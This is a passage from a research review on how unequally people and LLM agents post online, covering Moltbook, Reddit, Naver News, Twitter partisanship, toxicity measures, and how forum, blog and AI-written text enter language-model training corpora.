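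Writing was also more concentrated on Moltbook than in comparable parts of Reddit. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with the subreddits of the same names, such as philosophy and trading, over the same two weeks. The Gini coefficient was 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit, and the top 1% of users wrote 47.7% of the text items on Moltbook and 13.5% on Reddit. The paper also fitted lognormal distributions to both sites, with σ at 1.30 for Moltbook and 0.71 for Reddit. Under those distributions, the top 1% would write only about 15% of the items on Moltbook and 5% on Reddit. On both sites, a lognormal that describes most users reasonably well greatly underestimates how much the few most active ones write.

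In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) found that the median agent on Moltbook, a social network for LLM agents, had written one comment, while the most active had written 120,969. They suggest that patterns like this may come from basic mechanisms of interaction and not from anything specifically human. Moltbook shows that posting can become very unequal without a person deciding to write each post. But similar levels of inequality can have different causes, and people were heavily involved in Moltbook.

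Some of them deliberately flooded the site. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in an early sample, nearly all on a single day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one person was running all four with a script. Much of the concentration in early studies may therefore come from a few people's decisions. Exact copies, which made up 34.1% of the messages in Holtz's data, add to the problem.

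It is hard to tell how many of the other agents acted on their own. Li reasoned that an agent woken by a timer should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by hand should post irregularly. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had regular timing, and 54.8% had timing so irregular that Li classified them as human-influenced. But irregular timing is weak evidence of prompting by hand. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of a 40-day period, and 99 of them were irregular. Their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the most active one had a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Scripts that post in bursts are a more likely explanation than people typing prompts.

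One person can also run many agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) cites a security firm's investigation, which found that about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered agents. Only about 185,000 agents had posted or commented by October 2026, so many of the rest may have been idle. As on other sites, the share of text written by the most active accounts could differ from the share written by the most active people.

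Even an agent that acts alone follows instructions that someone chose. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 agents that ran on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five of them used the same model and differed only in a text file describing their personality. Messages averaged 9 words from the agent whose file told it to speak rarely, 92 from the agent with the default file, and 261 from a talkative explainer. The study tried only one agent per personality, but a 28-fold difference is too large to be chance. If language models were trained on Moltbook's text, a person's choice of personality file could therefore affect how much of that text came from their agent, even if every agent posted equally often.

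There is less evidence that upvotes make agents post more. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they do, from data on about 45,000 agents. It calculated the fraction of each agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one, and interpreted a fraction above one half as an increase in posting. This measure is unreliable because an agent that posts once a day for 30 days, and whose fifth post gets the most upvotes, scores 0.83 without posting any faster. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that feedback had a negligible effect on what agents wrote, although it may still have affected how much they wrote.

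Moltbook's own rules seem to have had a larger effect. Agents regularly download their checklist from the site, and Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's instructions to see what happened when the instructions changed. From 8 February, new agents could write at most three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4, almost entirely because the average number of comments fell from about 29 to less than one. A limit of 20 could cause such a fall only if a few new agents had been writing nearly all the comments. But the kind of agent joining the site may also have changed. On 9 February, according to Feng and colleagues, 96% of all posts were automated messages for trading a Moltbook token.

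Around 1 March, agents got a new checklist with an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and the number of posts per day fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to that instruction, but they had only four days of data from after the change, and the new checklist differed from the old one in other ways too. If they are right, that one instruction roughly halved agents' posting, whereas the civility reminder on Reddit had no measurable effect on how unequally people posted.

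## Whether the most active posters are more extreme or more hostile

Studies that describe heavy posters as "extreme" may be measuring strength of partisan feeling, position on an issue, hostility of tone or the sharing of falsehoods, and the evidence is much better for some of these than for others. These traits don't always occur together. A person can detest the opposing party and still hold moderate views on taxes and immigration, and someone who wants to abolish private property can argue for it politely. Rude comments are common under football reports, and people often share false news stories without being rude.

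### Strength of partisan feeling

In the United States, people with the strongest feelings about the two parties post about politics most often. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) showed this using the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that 7,449 US citizens answered after the 2020 election and 4,964 answered after the 2024 election. The survey samples citizens rather than accounts, so it includes people who read social media without posting and people who don't use it.

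Respondents rated Democrats and Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Törnberg used the ratings to measure *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly a person feels towards their own party and towards the other. Someone who gives Democrats 85 and Republicans 15 has a score of 70, and so does someone with the opposite ratings. In both years, people with higher scores posted about politics more often on Facebook and on Twitter.

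Between 2020 and 2024, political posting declined at every level of affective polarization, but its link with polarization became steeper, especially on Twitter. The least polarized people must therefore have cut back the most. Törnberg infers the steeper link from charts of average posting and does not test it formally. He also concludes that extreme partisans dominate the political discussion people see, but that depends partly on how many extreme partisans there are, which the charts don't show.

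Törnberg also estimated which party's voters wrote more of the posts. An ordinary survey estimate counts every Twitter user once, apart from a survey weight, w, that corrects for groups who were less likely to take part. His *post-weighted* estimate multiplies w by a number, f, for how often the person posts about politics. The value of f is 20 for people who post several times a day, then 10, 5 and 2 for lower frequencies, and 0 for people who never post. The partisan balance of posts, in percentage points, is

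100 × (total w·f of Democratic voters − total w·f of Republican voters) / (total w·f of all voters)

Suppose a survey has ten equally weighted users, six Democrats who each have an f of 2 and four Republicans who each have an f of 5. Democrats lead by 20 points among users, but Republicans lead by 25 points among posts because their f values add up to 20, compared with 12 for the Democrats.

By this measure, Democrats led Republicans by about 45 points in their share of Twitter posts in 2020. By 2024, Republicans had a modest lead, a swing of about 50 points. Ignoring other parties, the Democratic share of posts fell from a little over 70% to a little under half. Democratic voters still slightly outnumbered Republican voters among the site's users, but they were posting much less. On Facebook, the balance moved only modestly towards Republicans.

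The partisan lean of heavy posters on Twitter therefore reversed within four years, but the most polarized people remained the most frequent posters. A corpus combining posts from both years would lean less to one side than the 2020 posts alone, but its posts would be no milder. Any finding that heavy posters lean left or right should be reported with the date and site it applies to.

The size of the swing is uncertain because respondents reported their own posting, and committed partisans may remember their political posts better or exaggerate them. The frequency scale also compresses the differences between people. Its top category counts ten times as much as its lowest nonzero category, but Wojcik and Hughes found that the median member of Twitter's top 10% tweeted 69 times as often as the median user. A few very heavy posters could shift the real balance in either direction, and a survey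 of this size includes few of them. The results also apply only to posts about politics. In Pew Research Center's 2018–19 data, just 13% of tweets mentioned national politics, and a heavy poster's other tweets may have no partisan content.

### Positions on issues

There is less evidence about what heavy posters think on particular issues, but in introducing their Reddit experiment, Oswald and colleagues cite five earlier works for the claim that the most active producers hold more extreme opinions than the general population. Two studies examine these opinions, one by inferring them from behaviour on Twitter and the other by asking people directly.

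*Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (Atienza-Barthelemy, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) analysed tweets from 50 days in autumn 2017, when Catalonia's government held an independence referendum that the Spanish government opposed. The researchers had no survey of the users, so they inferred opinions from retweets, assuming that people usually retweet what they agree with.

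The researchers began with an "elite" of accounts that took part on many days and received many retweets. Two large communities within this elite each included politicians from only one side of the dispute. The researchers fixed the opinions of everyone in the pro-independence community at 1 and in the anti-independence community at −1. They then gave each remaining user the average opinion of the accounts that user had retweeted, and repeated the calculation as those accounts' values changed. A user who retweeted three accounts fixed at 1 and one fixed at −1 would end up at 0.5.

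Counting retweets, 78.5% of users posted fewer than ten tweets on the subject. The researchers compared users who had posted at least 10, 50 and 210 tweets. As the minimum rose, opinions clustered more tightly around the two poles and a smaller group between them. The entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out opinions are, fell from 0.54 to 0.37 and then to 0.08. The pro-independence share also grew, reaching 67% in the most active group.

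Part of this pattern may come from the method. The researchers chose the elite from highly engaged users and assigned them the most extreme values possible, so raising the activity minimum increases the proportion of users with those values. Estimates for people with only a few retweets are also noisy, which could make light users' opinions look more varied than they are. The middle group shrank only slightly, so some very active users held intermediate positions. That group probably reflects parties such as Podemos, which stood between the two camps.

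The day-by-day results fit the idea that occasional participants are more moderate. On ordinary days, most of the people tweeting were near one of the two extremes. Around the referendum and the declarations of independence, many more people joined in and the range of opinions widened. The average user still posted about three tweets a day, so the peaks in tweets came from newcomers rather than regulars tweeting more. But these results use the same inferred opinions, so any errors in those opinions would affect them too.

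*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking 432 Americans whether they were strongly left, leaning left, centre, leaning right or strongly right on each of four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Participants then looked at ten news articles about one event, clicked on one of the articles, and said whether they would like it or share it on social media.

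People at the far left said they would like or share the article about 50% of the time, and people at the far right about 47%, compared with between 30% and 40% for everyone else. This difference is modest. If people at the two extremes made up 20% of a site's users and reacted 48% of the time, while everyone else reacted 35% of the time, those at the extremes would account for about 26% of the reactions. How much people post varies far more than that, so most of the gap between heavy and light posters must come from something other than their positions on these issues.

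Participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and liking or sharing a post takes much less effort than writing a comment. If people with strong views are especially willing to write, the experiment understates the difference. But the people who write most might simply enjoy writing, whatever their views.

Even a modest difference can have a larger effect on what other people read. In a second experiment with 1,534 participants, D'Ignazi and colleagues ranked the articles by earlier participants' behaviour. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. In the other, a like or share added another 100 clicks to an article's popularity, and the left, centre and right each saw their own list. Participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more in the second version. Articles from centrist outlets fell from an average position of 2.4 out of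 10 in the first version to 3.9 on the left's list and 5.5 on the right's. The experiment changed both features together, so it can't separate their effects, but in the researchers' simulations each one made the articles people clicked on more extreme.

This amplification applies to readers who see the top of a ranked list, but a crawler that copies a whole discussion also collects the comments at the bottom.

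### Hostility on Naver News

The strongest evidence that heavy posters are ruder comes from Kim and Noh's study of Naver News. It covers 260 million comments by about 6.2 million users, all on articles that were among the day's 30 most read in one of six subject areas. On average between 2008 and 2020, the most active 10% of commenters wrote 50.11% of the comments, and the least active half wrote 14.99%. Depending on the subject, the top 1% wrote 24 to 31 times as many comments per person as the average commenter, or roughly a quarter to a third of the total.

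To measure hostility, Kim and Noh trained a classifier, KC-Electra, on hand-labelled Korean sentences and ran it on a random 1% of the comments from each of three groups. *Uncivil* comments contain profanity or personal attacks, and *hateful* comments disparage a social group, such as women, a religion or people from a particular region.

| Commenters, by activity | Civil | Uncivil | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
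| Least active 40% | 61.0% | 33.2% | 5.8% |
| Top 10%, excluding the top 1% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Top 1% | 40.0% | 44.8% | 15.2% |

A comment from the top 1% was 2.6 times as likely to be hateful as one from the least active 40%. Kim and Noh also calculated Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

By convention, an h of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. By that standard, the differences between the top 1% and the least active 40% were small, with absolute values of 0.31 for hateful comments, 0.24 for uncivil ones and 0.42 for civil ones. Light commenters were often hostile too, with 39% of their comments uncivil or hateful.

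For a language model, the important comparison is between counting every commenter equally and weighting them by how much they write. Kim and Noh published no hostility figures for people between the least active 40% and the top 10%, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that their rate of hateful comments was between the rates of those two groups, and that the top 1% wrote half of the top 10%'s comments. Between 6% and 9% of comments would then be hateful if every commenter counted equally, compared with 10% to 12% if every comment counted equally, which is the same as weighting by text volume when comments are of similar length. Heavy commenting would therefore make the share of hateful comments a third to a half higher than if everyone had commented equally often.

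Kim and Noh compared the most active 1% of commenters with the least active 40% within each subject area. The most active were still ruder, and the gap was especially large in politics. A preference for political stories, where everybody is ruder, therefore can't be the only reason heavy commenters look ruder.

The classifier is a weaker point. On labelled test sentences, 88% of the labels it assigned were correct (its precision), and it found 87% of the correct labels (its recall). But Korean commenters often disguise insults by recombining characters into new words, and Kim and Noh expect the classifier to miss many of these. Its training data could also lead it to mistake a neutral mention of a group for hatred. Kim and Noh added neutral sentences to reduce this problem, and four other Korean language models gave similar results. All five models could still share a bias against people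 who often mention regions or religions for innocent reasons.

The percentages describe comments, not people. Within the top 1%, the busiest accounts supplied the most comments to the sample, so a fairly small number of very hostile accounts could have raised the group's average. The data also cannot show whether hostile people choose to comment more or people become more hostile as they comment.

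### Do 3% of Reddit accounts write 33% of the content?

According to a widely repeated statistic, toxic accounts make up 3% of accounts on Reddit but write 33% of the content. It comes from *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2023), a study of English-language comments from January 2020 to June 2021. The researchers scored the comments with Perspective, a Google program that rates toxicity from 0 to 1, and called an account abusive if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 for severe toxicity. About 929,000 accounts met this definition, 3.1% of those that commented. They wrote 559 million comments, or 33.3% of the total.

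The abusive accounts wrote 33% of all comments, toxic or not. Fewer than 3% of their comments were toxic, and toxic comments made up 0.8% of the comments on the site. These accounts wrote all of the toxic comments by definition, because the researchers counted a comment as toxic only if it came from an account already classed as abusive.

The definition also makes abusive accounts likely to be prolific, because someone who writes more comments has more chances to write one that scores above 0.9. The abusive accounts averaged about 600 comments each, and the others about 39. Roughly 0.09% of all comments scored above 0.9. If every comment had that same chance of scoring that high, a user with 39 comments would have about a 3% chance of being classed as abusive, and a user with 600 comments about a 42% chance. Heavy posters would be greatly overrepresented among abusive accounts even if they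 were no ruder than anyone else.

An earlier version of the study, *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022), reports that the results did not change when the threshold was raised from one severely toxic comment to as many as five. That check doesn't remove the problem, because someone who writes little is even less likely to reach five by chance.

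Kumar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between how much a Reddit account posted and its toxic behaviour, and concluded that heavy use of the site does not by itself explain toxicity. A few accounts with very high post counts can distort a correlation in data this skewed, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. The result is still good evidence against the assumption that prolific Reddit posters are especially hostile. Accounts that posted toxic comments only occasionally made up 71% of abusive accounts and wrote 71% of the toxic comments.

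The Reddit and Naver News results do not necessarily conflict. Reddit covers many subjects, whereas the Naver comments all respond to popular news stories, and Kim and Noh counted ordinary insults as well as severe abuse. Kumar and colleagues also left out comments of more than 300 characters, so their data provide little evidence about the long comments that contribute the most text.

### How many people post toxic comments

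Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, compared the 3.1% figure with what people believe. In three surveys of 1,090 people in total, they described the Reddit study's method and asked what share of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. The average guess was about 43%.

Participants were much better at judging how much text the toxic accounts wrote. In the first survey, they estimated 38% of all content, close to the true 33%. They seem to have imagined that this content came from many people who each posted a little. Lee and colleagues also tested whether participants had misunderstood the word "toxic" by asking them to sort 20 real comments, half of which the program had classified as severely toxic. Participants sorted the comments accurately but still overestimated the number of toxic accounts.

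However, the true figure depends heavily on the threshold for counting a comment as severely toxic. When Lee and colleagues reanalysed the Reddit data with a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the share of accounts with such a comment rose from 3.1% to 13.9%. At 0.5 it was 33.1%, not very far below the participants' guesses.

Neither end of this range is a reliable count of rude people. Kumar and colleagues tested the 0.9 threshold on 16,000 comments that people had rated, and reported a precision of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.02. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

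F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

At that threshold, the program missed an estimated 99% of the comments that raters considered at least moderately toxic, so the 3.1% leaves out many people who post insults. Lower thresholds flag many comments that aren't toxic. When the researchers hand-checked comments from accounts that had never scored above 0.9, only 29% of those flagged at 0.8 were toxic, and only 19% of those flagged at 0.5.

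*Investigating toxicity changes of cross-community redditors from 2 billion posts and comments* (Almerekhi, Kwak and Jansen, 2022) used a different classifier and sample, and found that 13.3% of the Reddit commenters it studied published toxic comments. The sample consisted of 890,913 people who had commented in at least two of Reddit's 100 largest communities. This requirement excluded more than 80% of the people who commented in any of those communities. Those included wrote nearly 2,500 comments each on average between 2005 and 2020, so most were far more active than a typical user.

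Almerekhi and colleagues also found that 82% of these commenters were more toxic in some communities than in others. Hostility therefore depends partly on where someone is writing. A prolific poster may be combative in a political forum and helpful in one about bicycle repair, so a corpus that includes only the bicycle forum would contain none of that person's insults.

### False news

Researchers call the few people who share a large part of the false news on a site *supersharers*. Iyer mentions research showing that a tiny minority of Twitter users spread a disproportionate share of fake news before the 2020 US election. Lee and colleagues quote an earlier study that found a similar pattern on Facebook, where 8.5% of users had ever shared a false news article and fewer than 0.5% had shared ten or more. Participants in Lee and colleagues' own research guessed that these figures were 47%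 and 37%.

These studies identify supersharers by counting the false stories they share, so they don't show whether heavy posters in general share many false stories. To find that out, researchers would have to start with a site's most active users and check how many of them share false stories at all. Someone who posts a hundred comments on cricket matches may be as active as someone who posts a hundred links to invented election stories, but these studies would count only the second person as a supersharer.

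Sharing also adds little text to a corpus. A post that links to a false article may contain only the address and a headline. The article could enter the corpus from the publisher's site, however many people shared it.

### Heavy posters in support groups

Most of this research concerns news and politics, topics on which heavy posters can hold extreme views. Participation in support groups can be just as unequal. In the Facebook group for people with narcolepsy studied in *Using a Facebook Forum to Cope With Narcolepsy After Pandemrix Vaccination*, ten of the 774 members started 42% of the discussions. The study did not measure hostility, but there is little reason to think that people who start many discussions about living with an illness do so out of anger. The same goes for the experienced quitters who answered newcomers at StopSmokingCenter.

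Heavy posters in such groups can be unrepresentative even if they are not extreme or hostile. People with severe narcolepsy may have more reason to write about it, and quitters who stay on a forum for years are probably more committed to abstinence than those who relapse and leave. A model trained on these forums might learn too much from severe cases and successful quitters.

### Broader claims about online opinion

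Some writers combine these findings into a general account of how social media misrepresents the public. In *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) argue that norms on social media are often more extreme than norms offline, which leads people to misjudge what others think. beSpacific reprints the paper's abstract under the headline *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic*, but the abstract does not contain that claim. Van Bavel makes the paper's argument for a general audience in a Guardian column (copied by News Sniffer), where he describes what people see on social media as "a flood of extreme, emotionally charged content". That description fits Reddit badly, since 99% of the comments Kumar and colleagues analysed there were not severely toxic, though it may be fair for political arguments on some sites.

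Findings about communities can also be misreported as findings about people. A Stanford University study found that 1% of Reddit's communities started 74% of the conflicts between communities. The Outline's *One percent of Reddit users cause 75 percent of the drama* reports this correctly in its text, but its headline replaces communities with users. The share of users involved could be much larger or smaller than 1%, since a single community can have more than a million active users or only one.

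*The Tip of the Iceberg*, a review of earlier research with no new data, is more careful. Its abstract calls the gap between the few who write about politics and the many who read "a consistent finding across time, platforms, and cultural contexts". That is reasonable as a claim about how much people write. The paper also argues, in a passage Iyer quotes, that the most outspoken users may mislead observers about both the "variance of opinion distributions" and the "majority's leanings".

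Thinking the public is more divided than it is (an error about variance) is separate from misjudging which side more people are on (an error about leanings), and the evidence for the two is not equally good. Törnberg's surveys give some support for the first, because the most polarized Americans posted most often in both 2020 and 2024. The evidence for the second depends on the year. In 2020, Twitter's political posts greatly overstated support for the Democrats. In 2024, they leaned modestly Republican, and Donald Trump won the national popular vote by about 1.5 points. Someone who treated the 2024 posts as an opinion poll would have been roughly right about the balance between the parties, but would probably have overestimated how much ordinary voters on each side disliked the other.

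## How much of this writing ends up in training data

Heavy posters can influence a language model only if their text is in its training data. Forums and comment sections make up roughly 6% to 15% of the text in corpora built from the open web, depending largely on which quality filter the developer uses. Personal blogs make up about two to three times as much.

### Which posts developers can collect

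Many small forums are open to crawlers. The largest social networks have mostly closed their text to outside developers, although the networks can still license it or train their own models on it.

Until 2023, researchers could download most of Reddit's public comments from the Pushshift archive. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of building a corpus for the chipmaker Nvidia, and most of its 59 billion tokens of conversation came from that archive. Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, also used the archive, and about 3% of its three trillion tokens came from Reddit. Reddit has since restricted Pushshift and crawlers. In 2024 it signed deals that gave Google and OpenAI access to its posts, so those companies can get recent comments more easily than the makers of open corpora.

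X ended free access to its programming interface in 2023 and now forbids outside developers from training models on its posts. Its terms allow public posts to be used to train Grok, whose developer, xAI, merged with X in 2025. Facebook shows much of its content only to people who have logged in, but Meta trains its own models on adults' public posts. There seem to be no public figures for the share of either company's training data that comes from these posts. The extreme concentration that Pew Research Center measured on Twitter is therefore most relevant to Grok, and may matter little for models trained on the open web.

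### What filtering does to forum text

Parmar and colleagues cleaned their crawled pages by removing duplicates and then applying rules to reject likely junk. One rule discards documents of fewer than 50 words, and another discards those in which more than 85% of the lines lack closing punctuation. The second rule could easily remove a thread of one-line jokes but would keep a thread of long, carefully written advice. Removing duplicates does little to filter out a message that one person pastes into fifty discussions, because it compares whole documents and each discussion page is different.

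In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much forum text remains after such cleaning. They reduced 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl to 200 billion by cleaning the text and removing duplicates, then used a small classifier to sort the remaining pages into 24 formats. They applied two quality filters separately, each time keeping about 30 billion tokens from the highest-scoring pages. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, while DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

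| Format | Before quality filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Reference articles, such as Wikipedia's | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
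| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext filters each kept about 15% of the text overall, but FineWeb-Edu kept only about 8% of the text from comment sections and discussion forums, and DCLM-fasttext kept about 22%. Models trained on the filtered text averaged 54.2% and 55.1% on nine benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for a model trained without quality filtering. A developer therefore has good reason to use either filter, and the choice between them changes the share of comment text almost threefold.

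The classifier gives each page a single format, so comments below a news story may count as part of a news article. The 8.3% figure could therefore be too low.

Parmar and colleagues classified the documents in more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots, up to August 2023. They report that homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents, while conversation was sparse. "Conversation" covered exchanges such as interviews and podcast transcripts, and online comments had a separate category, so its scarcity is only weak evidence that text from forums and comment sections was scarce. The 65% is also broadly compatible with Wettig and colleagues' results. Their blogs, news, product pages and "about" pages add up to about 50% of the text, and the two studies defined their categories differently and cleaned their data to different degrees.

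These shares allow a rough estimate of how much prolific posters contribute. Comment sections and forums together make up 9.1% of the text before quality filtering, 5.6% after FineWeb-Edu and 15.0% after DCLM-fasttext. On Reddit, the most active 10% of a month's commenters probably write 71% to 78% of the comments. If the other sites are as unequal, their most active commenters and Reddit's together wrote between 4% and 12% of a filtered corpus. This assumes that heavy and light commenters write comments of similar length, and that the filters keep the same proportion of each group's comments.

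The second assumption is doubtful because filters favour some ways of writing over others. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans use. Most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans, especially when the text came from social media or song lyrics. An automatic classifier labelled 0.18% of documents as African American Language in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The classifier makes many mistakes, such as flagging lists of rappers' names, so part of this 200-fold gap may come from the removal of such lists. Even so, a prolific poster whose English is often filtered out could end up with less text in a corpus than an occasional poster whose posts read like an encyclopedia.

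### How votes and sampling change the mix

Developers have also used Reddit to choose pages from the rest of the web. For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI built a corpus called WebText from about eight million pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI included a page only if a post linking to it had a score (roughly upvotes minus downvotes) of at least three. WebText contained the linked pages but not the Reddit discussions about them.

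A vote threshold gives influence to people who vote, even if they write nothing. Someone who upvotes fifty links a day can help many pages reach a score of three. Voting can be as unequal as writing. On Essembly, where most actions were votes, the most active 10% of the longer-staying users accounted for about three quarters of all actions. Reddit doesn't publish who voted for what, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation there. The low threshold did limit the effect of mass voting, since WebText treated a page with a score of three the same as one with a score of 30,000.

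The influence of these votes grew with the next model. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI used an enlarged WebText that made up less than 4% of the available tokens, but sampled it so often that it supplied 22% of the training text. OpenAI also trained a filter to pick out Common Crawl pages that resembled WebText and other sources it considered good, so Reddit's voters helped select pages that nobody on Reddit had linked to. DCLM-fasttext is a similar filter. Its reference collection includes popular posts from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, which may be one reason so much forum text passes the filter.

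Developers who train on Reddit comments directly also use only some of them. Dolma excludes short comments and those with fewer than three votes. Parmar and colleagues kept only the longest chain of replies under each post. These chains are often a few persistent people answering one another, so this rule may favour prolific posters. But they also removed conversations that the Perspective program scored at 0.5 or more for toxicity, which would have cut many of the angriest exchanges.

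How often a source is sampled can matter as much as its size. Parmar and colleagues got their best results on English text with UniMax, which draws equally from every source until the smaller ones run out. Conversation made up about 5% of their English tokens. If UniMax drew 300 billion tokens from the 19 English datasets they list, using each text at most once, conversation would make up about 8% of the sample.

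### Blogs, Wikipedia and books

The most prolific human authors in a web corpus are probably bloggers and journalists, not commenters. A blogger who publishes 1,000 words a week writes 52,000 words in a year. The most active 1% of members at StopSmokingCenter averaged 860 posts over a period of up to 11 years, which would be 43,000 words if a typical post had 50 words. Staff journalists can easily write more than either. No one seems to have measured how unequally bloggers or journalists contribute to a corpus.

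Counting websites is only a partial substitute for counting authors, because a small site may well have a single author while a large blogging platform can host millions. In Wettig and colleagues' 200-billion-token corpus, about 18,500 sites supplied more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million sites supplied fewer.

Wikipedia records who wrote what, and editing there is very concentrated. Purdue University (2017) reports that the top 1% of its writers and editors created about 80% of the content during its first ten years, 2001 to 2010. *Early onset of structural inequality in the formation of collaborative knowledge, Wikipedia* (Yun, Lee and Jeong, 2016) covers the edit histories of 863 projects, including every language edition of Wikipedia and sister projects such as Wiktionary. Once a project passed about 10,000 edits, the Gini coefficient of edits per editor was typically 0.8 or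 higher. Inequality also rose with the number of edits when the researchers measured contributions in bytes, which is closer to what matters in training.

Wikipedia's top editors also tend to stay the same over time. Of the editors who ranked in the top 10% during one stretch of 10,000 edits, 58% did so again in the next. Wikipedia's rules require a neutral tone and let anyone rewrite a passage, so these editors have less room for personal opinion than bloggers do. They still influence which subjects get long articles and which sources the articles rely on.

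Books provide the closest thing to a direct measurement of author concentration in training data. BookCorpus, a collection of free e-books from the self-publishing site Smashwords, helped train early language models such as Google's BERT. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) could not count its authors because the collection has no structured information about them, so they examined the listings for all 65,556 free books on Smashwords in 2021, by 29,272 authors. The top 10% of authors by word count had written 59% of the words, and the top 10% by number of books had written 43% of the books. Measured by words, this is a little more concentrated than commenting on Naver News, where the most active 10% wrote half of the comments. BookCorpus took only books of at least 20,000 words, so its own figures could be different.

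Some of these authors counted more than once because their books were duplicated. BookCorpus contained 11,038 files but only 7,185 different books, six of which appeared five times. Bandy and Vincent estimate that about 3,490 people wrote the 7,185 books, but they swapped two digits of that number in their calculation. The corrected estimate is about 3,200.

Authorship of scientific papers can look far more evenly spread. *SMAuC* (2022) describes a corpus in which 92% of the people who wrote alone had written only one paper, and the other 8% had written just over 24% of the single-author papers. This may understate how much the busiest scientists write, because many publish mainly with co-authors. Yun and colleagues counted each researcher's solo and co-authored papers and found a Gini coefficient of about 0.8 in the countries that publish the most.

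### Text written by language models

A single company's language models may now have written a noticeable fraction of the web, which no person has ever done. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. If one company's models wrote or edited text on even a quarter of these pages, they contributed to about 6% of all crawlable pages.

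Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found a much lower share, 10%, for English-language pages in July 2026. The gap is surprising because both studies ran the same detector, Open Pangram, on pages from Common Crawl, and Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. But the two studies used different methods. Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues also adjust for the detector's errors, including the AI text it misses, and they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters and weighted their sample differently. These differences may explain the gap, but neither study tests this.

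Among recently published pages, the share is higher:

- Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew Research Center puts at 10% to 15% of each sample.
- A study by researchers from Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford, whose abstract appears in drwebdomain.blog's *New Research* (2026), classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.
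- The firm Graphite found that AI wrote most of the text in about half of new English-language articles, a share that has been roughly flat since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

Training data probably contains a smaller share of AI text than the newest crawl, because developers usually combine snapshots from many years. AI text is also less common on the best-connected sites (11.6% of pages) than on the least connected (27.5%), which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. None of these studies gives a separate figure for forums. Quality filters could raise or lower the share of AI text. DCLM-fasttext, which favours pages that resemble GPT-4's conversations, might also favour pages that a similar model wrote, but Wettig and colleagues did not examine this.

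It is also unclear who should count as the author of such a page. When a roofing company asks a chatbot to describe its services, the company decides what the page is about, but the model generates most of the words. When someone uses a model only to tidy an essay, the opinions are still their own. The percentages include both cases, so they overstate how much of the web reflects a model's own tendencies.

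### Why nobody can count the authors

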